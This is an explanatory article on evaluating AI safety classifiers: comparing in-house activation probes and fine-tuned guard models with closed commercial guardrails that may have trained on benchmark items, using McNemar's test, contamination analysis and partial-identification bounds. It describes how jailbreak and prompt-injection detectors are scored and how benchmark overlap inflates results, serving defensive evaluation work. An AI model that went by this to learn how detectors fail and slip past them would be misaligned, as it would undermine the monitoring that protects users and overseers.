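# Comparing In-House Safety Detectors with Closed Commercial Classifiers That May Have Trained on the Test Set

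## What is being compared, and how are safety classifiers scored?

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether text entering or leaving an AI system is harmful. Many developers call it a guardrail model or a moderation model. It can screen users' prompts, a language model's responses, or the web pages, emails and other tool outputs that an AI agent reads. Some classifiers look for harmful content, such as requests for help with weapons or messages that encourage self-harm. Others look for attempts to take control of the model through jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get the model to break its rules, or prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read.

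A company that needs such a classifier can build one or rent one. To choose, it can run both on the same public benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled examples, and compare the scores. But vendors of commercial classifiers generally keep their training data secret. If that data included the benchmark's items or close variants of them (called overlap or contamination), the commercial score may be higher than the classifier would get on new material, and an outsider cannot inspect the data to find out. Working out what the comparison can still establish is a measurement problem, and medical researchers have long dealt with related problems in evaluating diagnostic tests.

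### In-house detectors and closed services

An in-house detector is a safety classifier whose training data the evaluator knows and controls. A common kind in 2026 is the linear probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes at every layer as it reads a text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives a typical recipe. It averages one layer's activations over the last eight tokens (word fragments) of the prompt, which yields 4,096 numbers for the model Llama-3.1-8B, and rescales them to a common range. It then fits a logistic regression to the rescaled numbers *x*, learning a weight vector *w* and an offset *b* so that the score *w · x + b* is high for unsafe prompts and low for safe ones. A few hundred labelled examples are enough. The probe adds very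 little computation because the model computes its activations anyway.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in its Gemini models. They kept every test prompt out of the training data. They also knew that the probe had trained on the type of material in five of their nine test categories, which is information that customers of a commercial service don't have about its classifier.

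Other designs differ mainly in what input they use and when they score it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that score a response while the model is still producing it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) presents the Iris Cyber Probe, which uses activations from all of a model's layers and updates a harm score at every token. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a detector that is a six-layer neural network on top of Llama-3.1-8B. Its data come from WildJailbreak, a public set of 261,000 prompts, with 80% used for training and the rest for validation and testing.

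A developer can also fine-tune a small language model, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of harmful and benign text. This approach remains competitive. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies text by reasoning from a written policy, acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform that model.

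Gpt-oss-safeguard, Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian are open-weight models, so anyone can download them, freeze the version and run them privately. But open weights do not reveal what the developer trained on, so these models' training data may also overlap with the test set.

Customers can use a closed classifier only through an interface, and its weights and training data are undisclosed. Different classifiers return different kinds of output. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which scan user prompts and tool responses for attacks, return true or false. Model Armor reports a match or no match for each of its filters, according to Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails give each text one of four confidence levels in each of six categories, and the customer picks a "filter strength" that determines which levels to block, as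 AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains. Check Point AI Guardrails, the service of the security company Lakera, returns a flag and, since June 2026, one of five confidence levels for each detector, according to Lakera's *Enhanced Breakdown Response* (2026).

OpenAI's omni-moderation model returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* describes an interface with severity scores on the same scale. But Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) note in *CorrectGuard* that commercial guardrails often expose only discrete decisions. In their own experiments, they treated three open-weight models as if they were closed.

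The vendors describe their training data only in general terms. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says the model was trained and tested on "both production and public data". AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, which covers the company's generative AI services as a whole, says they may be trained and tested on open-source datasets but names none. Lakera's *Evaluation Datasets* recommends six public datasets to customers who want to test the company's product, but does not state whether Lakera trained on them.

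The threshold and the version can also be unclear. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one user asks the company to publish the cut-off behind its flag so that developers don't have to guess it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. Lakera returns build information on request, so an evaluator can record which version they tested. According to Lakera's *Screen content for threats*, a project in "detect" mode always returns a top-level flag of false, whatever the detectors found, so an evaluator who overlooks this setting could record a sensitivity of zero for a working classifier.

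### The two-by-two table

For example, an evaluator might run an in-house detector and a closed classifier on a benchmark of 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. The evaluator first sets the in-house detector's threshold so that both systems flag the same share of benign prompts.

| | Harmful prompts (500) | Benign prompts (500) |
|---|---|---|
| In-house detector flags | 400 | 25 |
| In-house detector passes | 100 | 475 |
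| Closed classifier flags | 440 | 25 |
| Closed classifier passes | 60 | 475 |

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests fill in the same kind of table. They call the test under evaluation the index test and the procedure that supplies the accepted diagnosis, such as a biopsy, the reference standard. Here each classifier is an index test, and the reference standard is the procedure that labeled the benchmark. These terms fit better than "ground truth" because a label is also the output of a procedure with its own settings. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) took many of their labels from an automated toxicity scorer and counted anything above 0.5 as unsafe. When they raised that cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of items labeled unsafe fell from 90.6% to 24.5%.

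Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of harmful items that a classifier flags. The in-house detector flags 400 of 500, or 80%, and the closed classifier flags 440 of 500, or 88%. Specificity is the share of benign items that a classifier passes. Both classifiers pass 475 of 500, or 95%. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, which is 5% for both.

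Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, 400/425 or 94% for the in-house detector. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity in a single number, their harmonic mean, and in terms of the table it works out as

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

That gives 800/925 = 0.86 for the in-house detector and 880/965 = 0.91 for the closed classifier. Many comparisons use F1 as their headline figure, including Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which ran omni-moderation and a range of open-weight models on three public datasets. F1's weakness is that it depends on how common harmful items are. In ToxicChat, one of those datasets, about 7% of prompts are toxic. With that mix and the same sensitivity and specificity, the in-house detector's precision would fall to about 55% and its F1 to about 0.65. Comparing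 F1 scores from different benchmarks is therefore of little use.

Accuracy, the share of all items that a classifier gets right, doesn't show how its errors divide between wrongly flagging benign items and missing harmful ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on seven benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Gemma-2-9B and gpt-4.1-mini had similar accuracy, at 83% and 85%. But Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 6% and missed 25%.

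Much of that kind of difference comes from the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. The threshold and the two error rates it produces make up the classifier's operating point. Harsh and colleagues tested 14 models, including Qwen Guard, which labels each item safe, unsafe or controversial. When they counted "controversial" as unsafe, Qwen Guard caught 84% of harmful items, the most of any model. When they counted "controversial" as safe, it caught 47% and would have ranked tenth. Their precision figures imply that counting "controversial" as unsafe also raised the share of safe items flagged from about 7% to about 46%, an increase that is easy to overlook in a table ranked by recall.

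One response is to report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which covers every threshold at once. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. However, a high AUC doesn't guarantee good performance at any particular threshold. Tsatsos tested probes on a separate set of prompts, where they beat a classifier that used only the words by 0.03 to 0.20 AUC. The probes still flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

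AUC also needs graded scores, which many closed services withhold. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) converted commercial labels such as low, medium and high into numbers and computed a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. The conversion is reasonable, but it cannot restore distinctions that the vendor has removed. A service that returns only true or false gives a single point on the ROC curve. Joining that point to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area equal to the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.915 for the closed classifier in the example. This usually understates the AUC that the hidden scores would give. Comparing sensitivities at the same false-positive rate is safer, so the example holds both classifiers at 5%.

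### Is an eight-point lead more than chance?

The closed classifier leads by 8 percentage points. Since both classifiers saw the same prompts, an evaluator can compare which prompts each one caught, as well as how many. Hu's benchmark allows this for every pair of its models, because Hu scored them on identical items and released the individual decisions. For the 500 harmful prompts in the example, the paired results are as follows.

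| | Closed classifier catches | Closed classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house detector catches | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| In-house detector misses | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 440 | 60 | 500 |

Only the prompts on which the two classifiers disagree help determine which is more sensitive. They agree on 400 prompts, of which both caught 370 and both missed 30. Of the 100 on which they disagree, the closed classifier caught 70 and the in-house detector caught the other 30.

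McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, works from those disagreements alone. Suppose the classifiers were equally sensitive. Each disagreement would then be like the toss of a fair coin, and 100 tosses would give the closed classifier about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. It got 70, which is four standard deviations too many. The test statistic is the square of that distance, and the usual formula reaches it directly from the two counts:

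χ² = (70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 40² / 100 = 16.

The threshold for significance at the conventional 5% level is 3.84. If the classifiers were equally sensitive, a value of 16 or more would occur about once in 16,000 such comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from roughly 4 to 12 percentage points. If the evaluator had ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate sets of 500 prompts, the statistic would have been only 11.9, because that calculation doesn't account for the classifiers mostly succeeding and failing on the same items. Each classifier flags 25 benign prompts, so any disagreements between them on those prompts must balance, leaving no difference to test.

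The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. But many jailbreak collections contain dozens of variations on a single template, and a classifier that recognises the template will catch them all. In such a benchmark, 100 disagreements may amount to far fewer independent observations, and 16 would overstate the evidence.

Even with fully independent prompts, the test can only rule out luck as an explanation for the closed classifier's lead. It uses only the counts 70 and 30, so the statistic is 16 whether the closed classifier caught those 70 prompts because it recognises kinds of harm that the in-house detector misses, or caught many of them because the vendor had trained on them. A bigger benchmark would not distinguish these explanations. With ten times as many prompts in the same proportions, the statistic would rise to 160, even if the lead came entirely from prior exposure.

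## How does a test set get into a classifier's training data, and what does that do to its score?

A vendor can train on a benchmark without meaning to. Developers of safety classifiers collect labelled examples from many public sources, and a dataset published for testing works just as well for training. Some developers have searched their own training data for test items and reported the results.

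### Training on the test split

Dataset creators usually provide a training split for building models and a test split for measuring them. Overlap arises most directly when a developer trains a classifier on the test split, including its labels. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this "cheating", but it can also happen by mistake.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe such an oversight in their own work at the company Billennium. They built a Polish safety classifier by fine-tuning HerBERT, a small Polish language model, on 26,248 texts from public datasets and their own synthetic data. They wanted to test it on public benchmarks, and PL-Guard looked ideal because it was hand-labelled and included 200 safe texts. Before reporting any scores, they checked how many items from each benchmark were already in their training and validation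 data. They counted only exact matches, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing.

| Benchmark | Items | Found in the developers' data | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | Excluded it |
| PL-Guard, adversarial version | 900 | 765 | Excluded it |
| KLEJ CBD | 1,000 | 149 | Tested on the other 851 |
| BAN-PL | 24,000 | 461 | Tested on the other 23,539 |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | Tested on all items |
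| PolyGuardPrompts-PL | 1,725 | 0 | Tested on all items |
| Gadzi Język | 520 | 0 | Tested on all items |

Both PL-Guard test splits had entered the training data as ordinary sources. Their names contained the word "test", but the developers noticed only when they audited the data source by source. They point out that PL-Guard's careful labelling made it attractive as training material as well as a good benchmark.

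On PL-Guard, the classifier separated unsafe from safe texts with an F1 of 0.997 and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones. It did no worse on the adversarial version. On the four other external benchmarks, after the developers had removed any matches, its F1 was between 0.56 and 0.67. Górski and colleagues attribute the PL-Guard scores to memorisation and base no claims on them. The gap doesn't measure how much memorisation raised the PL-Guard scores, because the benchmarks test different things. BAN-PL, for example, records whether moderators removed a post. Measuring the effect would require retraining the classifier without PL-Guard and testing it again.

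Exact matching also misses near-duplicates. The developers note that 38% of their validation set came from PolEval, the collection that KLEJ CBD was drawn from, so near-duplicates could have passed the check.

These developers had full access to their data and still overlooked almost an entire benchmark in it. A vendor that has not searched its training data for the test items could therefore sincerely deny having trained on them and be wrong.

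### Less direct routes

It is also normal practice for a developer to train on the training split of the dataset that supplies the test. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), for instance, describes a guardrail fine-tuned on the training split of WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The classifier doesn't see the test items, so this isn't strictly overlap, but it learns the dataset's typical topics, phrasing and labelling rules. According to *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023), such training doesn't distort comparisons between models that all used the same split. It does distort a comparison between a vendor's classifier that was trained on the split and an in-house detector that wasn't.

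Public datasets also copy from one another. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated a prompt-injection detector on 16 public benchmarks and searched for near-duplicates across them. They describe prompts that recur in several datasets with conflicting labels as the most common hidden data problem when people combine benchmarks. A single copy can matter. In an image-recognition experiment, *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) identified 1,462 test images on which particular training images had a significant influence. For 1,298 of them, only one training image did.

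Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a 0.6-billion-parameter guardrail for Russian and English in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. After training it, they searched its 736,803 training texts for items from the benchmarks they had used. They found at least 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection set, 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, 10.0% of the attacks in S-Eval and 3.2% of ToxicChat. The Russian set came from a repository they had also used for training. The S-Eval overlap was all in one category, whose public jailbreak templates appeared word for word in the training data. The Aegis overlap remained even though they had tried to remove that benchmark's items while assembling the data. A stricter filter would have removed too many harmless Russian examples that only shared a topic with the test items.

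Synthetic variants are harder to find. Oblakov and colleagues made some of their training examples by disguising prompts from the Russian repository, but their search for shared word sequences cannot detect disguised or translated items. Their English prompt-injection set consists of the same 4,417 attacks as the Russian one, yet the search found only 0.07% overlap. They warn that this figure is not evidence that the English items were new to the model. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier researchers counted even simple rewording and translation as contamination.

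Developers can also imitate a benchmark without copying any of its items. Górski and colleagues noticed that Gadzi Język consists of commands, such as "Write how...", while most of their training texts were statements. They added 340 synthetic prompts about crime in the benchmark's style, and F1 for that category rose from 0.675 to 0.985. In a more controlled comparison, removing all the synthetic data lowered the average F1 across categories from 0.633 to 0.472. If real users write such commands, the synthetic data also improves detection in practice. But part of the gain may apply only to this benchmark, and searching the training data for copies of test items would not reveal the imitation.

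The language model underneath a classifier may have been trained on the benchmark during pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text. Goehausen and Sousa write that public prompt-injection datasets "almost certainly appear in the pretraining data" of any modern detector built on such a model. They include their own system and call the problem a property of the field. They infer this from how widely websites index the datasets, and did not measure the exposure. If they are right, the problem affects in-house probes on Llama as well as commercial services, so it doesn't automatically favour the closed classifier. The effect may still differ between detectors, because some datasets may have appeared in only some base models' training data, or more often in some than in others.

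A classifier can also learn from a teacher, a larger model that writes or labels its training examples. *Safety Through Reasoning* trained its guardrail on explanations written by DeepSeek-R1. If a teacher had memorised a benchmark's answers, it could pass them on through its labels and explanations, and searching the classifier's training data for the benchmark's wording might not reveal the leak. The paper did not test for this, so it illustrates how such a leak could happen but does not show that one would raise scores.

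### Seeing the text and seeing the label

Some of these routes expose a classifier only to the text of a test item, while others also expose it to the label. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* treats exposure to the test split's labels as the most harmful kind of contamination and says it completely invalidates an experiment.

The label matters more than the prompt's text because the label is what a safety classifier has to produce. Fine-tuning moves the classifier's output for each training prompt closer to that prompt's label, so fine-tuning on a test item teaches the classifier the answer that the evaluator will later check for. Training on the same prompt as unlabelled web text teaches a model which words tend to follow which, but does not directly train it to score the prompt as harmful or benign.

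Experiments on other tasks mostly support this. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang et al., 2025) studied models that write, translate and summarise computer code. It compared the scores of two large models, LLaMA and StarCoder, on items from their known pretraining data and on lightly altered versions of those items. When the models had seen only the input, scores differed by less than 4%, which was not significant. When they had seen the input together with the correct output, they scored about 6% to 22% higher on the original items.

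Later training can weaken the effect. Yang and colleagues also pretrained the smaller model GPT-2 on paired inputs and outputs from the test set, which raised its scores. Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 other examples removed the advantage, but a few passes over 500 examples did not. For a closed classifier, this suggests that labelled test items in the vendor's fine-tuning data are a greater concern than copies in the base model's pretraining data. However, writing code is very different from flagging prompts, so the percentages may not apply to classifiers.

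Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found an apparent exception in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*. They pretrained GPT-2 models with and without test items in the data. On a reading-comprehension test, adding the answers helped more than adding the text alone. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 54.9% with the text alone but only to 51.0% with the labels as well. SST-2 is the only text-classification task they tried, so it is the closest to safety classification. But about 56% of its items are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three models. Results from such weak models are little evidence of how a capable classifier would use the labels.

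*Data Contamination* (2022) describes an experiment that put labelled test items into the pretraining data of the language model BERT, then fine-tuned the model and compared its accuracy on seen and unseen items. Memorising the labels did not guarantee better accuracy on the seen items. The effect depended partly on the learning rate and on where in the pretraining data the items appeared.

Some safety benchmarks, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests, so a web page that reproduces the list and describes it as harmful reveals every label. Exposure can also lower a classifier's score. When two safety datasets label the same prompt differently, a classifier that learned one dataset's label will be marked wrong on the other.

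### How much does overlap add?

A simple formula connects the amount of overlap to the score:

observed score = (1 − c) × score on unseen items + c × score on seen items,

where c is the share of test items that were in the training data. Suppose that in the running example the closed classifier had trained on 100 of the 500 harmful prompts, so c is 0.2. If it catches all 100 of those and 85% of the other 400, its observed sensitivity is

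0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 100% = 88%.

That is 440 prompts, as in the example. If the seen prompts were as hard as the others, the classifier would have caught about 85% of them without training on them. Overlap would then account for three points of its eight-point lead.

The formula works for any score that is a share of items, such as sensitivity, specificity or accuracy, but not directly for F1 or AUC. The relevant overlap is among harmful items for sensitivity and among benign items for specificity. Overlap among benign items can also distort the comparison. In the example, the evaluator set the in-house detector's threshold to match the closed classifier's false-positive rate of 5%, or 25 of 500 benign prompts. If the closed classifier had trained on 100 of those prompts and wrongly flagged none of them, its false-positive rate on the other 400 would be 25/400, or 6.25%. The evaluator would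 have held the in-house detector to a stricter standard than the closed classifier meets on new material.

The formula is always true as an average of two groups, but using it to estimate inflation requires assumptions. One is that seen and unseen items are equally hard. If the 100 seen prompts were easy and the classifier would have caught 95 of them anyway, its sensitivity without overlap would have been 87%, and the inflation only one point.

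Oblakov and colleagues' guardrail caught 99.6% of the S-Eval attacks in the category that overlapped with its training data and 78.4% of the rest, or 80.6% overall. But the overlapping category is a distinct type of attack, which may have been easier to detect even without the overlap. *GuardNet* (2026) reports near-perfect results for a detector on a test with acknowledged partial leakage, but an AUC of only 0.747 on 200 unseen prompts. Those prompts came from a different benchmark, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that guardrails can also do worse on newly written prompts, but those prompts may be harder.

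The calculation also assumes a single memorisation rate, meaning that training on any item helps equally. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to doubt this. A model can work out the label of a typical item from many similar ones, but may have to memorise the label of an unusual one. A classifier might therefore gain little from training on a standard jailbreak and much more from training on an unusual one.

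The gains also vary between models and tests. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports accuracy gains from 1.9 to 78.7 percentage points in language models deliberately trained on benchmarks. The smallest and largest gains were on the same benchmark, RepliQA, with different models. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on three copies of six benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on average than a version trained on other material, but the gain was 18 points on one mathematics competition and zero on another.

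Oblakov and colleagues saw little effect from overlap when they tested their safety classifier, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, on the Aegis-2.0 prompts. Removing 199 exact matches left its F1 at 0.823, and removing every prompt that shared at least half its word sequences with the training data lowered it to 0.809. The amount of training may help explain the contrast with Baszta. HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained for two passes over 464,092 examples, whereas the Baszta developers trained their leading configurations for ten passes over a far smaller set. Neither team tested this explanation. Even an exact figure for the overlap between a closed classifier's training data and a test set would therefore not show how much the classifier's score had risen.

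### How often can outsiders check?

A few developers publish useful checks of their own data. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports that the training data for a guardrail called Tri-Guard shared no sequence of ten or more words with its test sets, which makes verbatim copying unlikely but doesn't rule out paraphrases. *StepGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, used a language model to measure similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmarks. It also reports no systematic decline when the guardrail was retrained without examples whose tools closely resembled those in the benchmarks. Retraining gives stronger evidence because it measures what the similar examples contributed, but it requires access to the training data and the ability to retrain the model.

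Such disclosure is uncommon. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) examined 41 documents that report AI test results: 21 released by seven organisations and 20 evaluation papers. It checked whether each document addressed five ways a system can get help with a test, including training on the items themselves and learning the pattern behind them. No document addressed all five. The study's two coders often disagreed on individual questions, so its detailed percentages are rough.

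Published comparisons of guardrails can also omit this issue. Harsh and colleagues used four public datasets, but the five limitations they listed did not include possible overlap with the models' training data.

Outsiders must rely on what the vendor tells them about a closed classifier's training data. *Gaperon* (2025) makes the same point about language models with undisclosed training data. Vendors may describe their data in general terms without saying which benchmarks they excluded or how they searched for copies. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a closed model's exposure to test items can often be truthfully recorded only as "unknown". Goehausen and Sousa treat the scores vendors report for their own products as upper bounds, because the training data may overlap with the test. That is a sensible rule of thumb, although overlap can sometimes lower a score when labels conflict.

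## What follows if the closed classifier wins, and what follows if it loses?

An evaluator who doesn't know whether, or how much, the vendor trained on test items can still learn from the comparison, but learns much more if the closed classifier loses. Training on test items would have given it an advantage, so a loss is good evidence that it is worse than the in-house detector, but a win may be due only to that advantage.

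This asymmetry argument needs three premises:

1. Training on test items never lowers the closed classifier's score.
2. The in-house detector did not train on the test items or on close variants of them.
3. Neither the labels nor the operating points favour one of the classifiers.

If the running example's results were reversed, the in-house detector would catch 440 of the 500 harmful prompts and the closed classifier 400, a lead of 8 points, with both still flagging 25 benign prompts. If the closed classifier trained on 100 of the harmful prompts and caught them all, it caught 300 of the other 400, or 75%. The in-house detector trained on none of the prompts, so its 88% should hold for both groups if they are equally hard, which gives it a 13-point lead on the prompts neither system has seen. With no overlap, its lead is 8 points. The in-house detector is ahead either way, so the evaluator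 doesn't need to know whether the closed classifier trained on the test set. McNemar's statistic is again 16, and overlap can only have made it smaller.

The closed classifier leads by 88% to 80% in the original result, but this doesn't settle which system is better, because overlap between its training data and the test set can put the weaker system ahead. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* also compares the model that had trained on six benchmarks with a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples. The clean version scored higher on average over those six, by 61% to 53%, but the contaminated version led by 44.5% to 37.5% on one of them, Minerva Math, so anyone comparing the two on that benchmark alone would have picked the wrong model.

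Goehausen and Sousa report both outcomes for their own prompt-injection detector, Gate. On the deepset benchmark, Gate's F1 of 90.8% beat the 88.0% that the makers of a rival detector, Sentinel v2, had reported for it. On BIPIA, Gate scored 80.2%, below JavelinGuard's self-reported 88.0%. By the asymmetry argument, the win is evidence that Gate is better, but the loss doesn't show that it is worse. However, Gate's scores come from cross-validation, in which each version of the detector trained on other items from the same datasets. This gives Gate its own advantage, which makes the deepset win weaker evidence. Labels biased towards the in-house detector would also weaken the evidence from a win.

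### How much overlap would cancel the lead?

An "undecided" lead could be anything from near-certain to worthless, so it helps to estimate how much overlap would explain it. In the original example, the closed classifier leads by 40 prompts. Overlap explains the whole lead if the classifier caught 40 prompts only because it had trained on them. The amount of overlap needed depends on how many of the test prompts in its training data it would have caught anyway.

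Suppose the seen prompts are a random sample of the harmful ones, and the classifier catches every one of them. If it is really no better than the in-house detector, it would have caught 80% of them without any training on them. Each 100 seen prompts therefore add 20 catches, and 200 seen prompts add the 40. So an overlap of 40% is the breakdown point, the smallest overlap that would be enough to cancel the observed lead. The mixture formula agrees:

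0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 100% = 88%.

If the classifier catches only a share *s* of the prompts it trained on, solving the same formula for the overlap gives

breakdown point = (88% − 80%) / (*s* − 80%).

A classifier may not remember every prompt it trained on. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch on text that contained multiple-choice test questions. Their largest model correctly answered 52% of held-out questions, 68% of those it had seen four times and 95% of those it had seen 144 times. Fine-tuning a classifier is a different kind of training, but 95% is a reasonable figure for strong, imperfect memory. If *s* is 95%, the breakdown point rises to 53%. If *s* is 90%, it rises to 80%. If *s* is 88% or less, no amount of overlap could explain the lead, because the classifier would be doing at least as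 well on the unseen prompts as on the seen ones.

These pairs of values lie on what the economists Masten and Poirier (2017) call a breakdown frontier in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*. They fix a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that still support it, whereas analysts usually fix their assumptions and report the resulting estimate. Here the conclusion is that the closed classifier is better on unseen prompts, and the two assumptions concern the overlap and the catch rate on seen prompts. A vendor and a sceptical customer can agree on where the frontier lies even if they disagree about which values are plausible.

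The 40% breakdown point is also an estimate from a sample. If the classifier catches everything it has seen, the breakdown point is one minus the ratio of its misses to the in-house detector's, or 1 − 60/100. A standard formula for the ratio of two paired proportions gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 26%. Masten and Poirier also use one-sided limits, because the aim is to find how much a conclusion can safely withstand. An evaluator who wants to allow for chance should therefore trust the closed classifier's lead only if overlap is below roughly a quarter, again assuming that the seen prompts are a random sample.

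That assumption matters a great deal. If the vendor ran the benchmark, collected the prompts its classifier missed and added 40 of them to the next round of training, every one could become an extra catch, and an overlap of only 8% would cancel the lead. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which discusses tests of AI capabilities, suggests that the overlap usually favors easy items instead. It argues that hard items are less likely to appear verbatim in training data because specialists write them in controlled settings and they circulate less. If the closed classifier would have caught 95% of the seen prompts anyway, training on 200 of them would add at most 10 catches, and most of its lead would survive.

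### What range of sensitivities fits the result?

The same reasoning gives a range for the closed classifier's sensitivity on unseen prompts. Suppose the evaluator assumes that overlap is at most 60%, or 300 of the 500 harmful prompts. The classifier caught 440 prompts in total. Its sensitivity on unseen prompts is lowest if it had seen 300 prompts and caught them all, because it then caught only 140 of the 200 unseen ones, or 70%. If overlap never lowers a score, that sensitivity can't exceed the observed 88%. Without this second assumption it could be as high as 100%, since the classifier could have caught all 200 unseen prompts and missed 60 of the seen ones. The in-house detector's 80% falls within the 70% to 88% range.

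Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data confine a quantity to a range that a larger sample would not reduce to a single value. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, recommends starting with the range that the data alone support, then adding assumptions to see how far each one narrows it. Stronger assumptions give a narrower but less believable range, a trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. In the example, the data and the 60% limit give a range of 70% to 100%. The premise that overlap never hurts removes everything above 88%, so anyone who doubts that premise is left with the wider range.

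Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derived the general formulas. Let *Q* be the observed share and λ the largest possible share of erroneous observations. If errors occur independently of the true values, the true share lies between

(*Q* − λ) / (1 − λ) and *Q* / (1 − λ).

If errors can affect any observations, the true share lies between *Q* − λ and *Q* + λ, where *Q* is the observed share and λ is the largest possible share of errors. This range and the one for independent errors are both cut off at 0 and 1. Horowitz and Manski applied them to US household incomes in 1989. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000, but up to 12.1% of households had not fully answered the survey. The true share was between 44.8% and 58.6% if errors were independent, and between 39.4% and 63.6% without that assumption.

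For a classifier, an "erroneous observation" is a result on a prompt it trained on, and independence means that those prompts are a random sample. The following ranges are for the sensitivity the closed classifier would have had on the benchmark's harmful prompts without any overlap between its training data and the benchmark. They still assume that overlap never lowers a score, so their upper limit is 88%.

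| Largest possible overlap | Seen prompts are a random sample | Seen prompts may be any of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 87% to 88% | 80% to 88% |
| 20% | 85% to 88% | 68% to 88% |
| 40% | 80% to 88% | 48% to 88% |
| 60% | 70% to 88% | 28% to 88% |

Without random exposure, the bounds become too wide to be much use even at modest overlap. An evaluator who relies on the narrower bounds should have some reason to think the vendor collected the prompts without regard to how its classifier did on them.

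Sampling error widens the ranges further. The observed 88% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 91%. For 60% overlap with random exposure, the formula converts the lower end of that interval to about 63%, so the range becomes 63% to 91%. The bottom moves more than the top because the formula divides by 0.4, which turns an error of one point in the observed sensitivity into two and a half points.

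Overlap between the in-house detector's training data and the test set would add further uncertainty. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) considers a choice between two treatments when some patients' outcomes are unusable. The range of possible differences between the treatments is as wide as the sum of the unusable shares for each treatment. An in-house detector with no overlap adds nothing to that width, which is a good reason to keep test examples out of its training data. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) uses related bounds to estimate how common harmful texts are when nobody has reliable labels.

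All these ranges concern the unseen part of one benchmark, which may not resemble new material. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses the same mixture formula and states that it requires the model's behaviour on unseen items not to change with the amount of exposure. Jailbreak collections can easily break that condition. A classifier that trained on half of the prompts built from one template will probably recognise the other half and score higher on them than on prompts from a template that wasn't in its training data. The floor of 70% therefore doesn't carry over to new attacks.

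### When does overlap lower a score?

An in-house win is convincing only if training on test items never hurts the closed classifier, and there are ways in which it can.

Vendors don't share a definition of harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes that organisations often devise their safety categories independently, and that a category such as privacy violation can mean very different things in different settings. A vendor may have trained on the benchmark's prompts but labelled them according to its own policy. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists a public dataset of 60,000 prompts with three labels: benign, prompt injection, and direct request for harmful behaviour. A vendor could reasonably train an injection detector to pass the direct requests. An evaluator who counts everything except "benign" as an attack would then mark those passes as misses.

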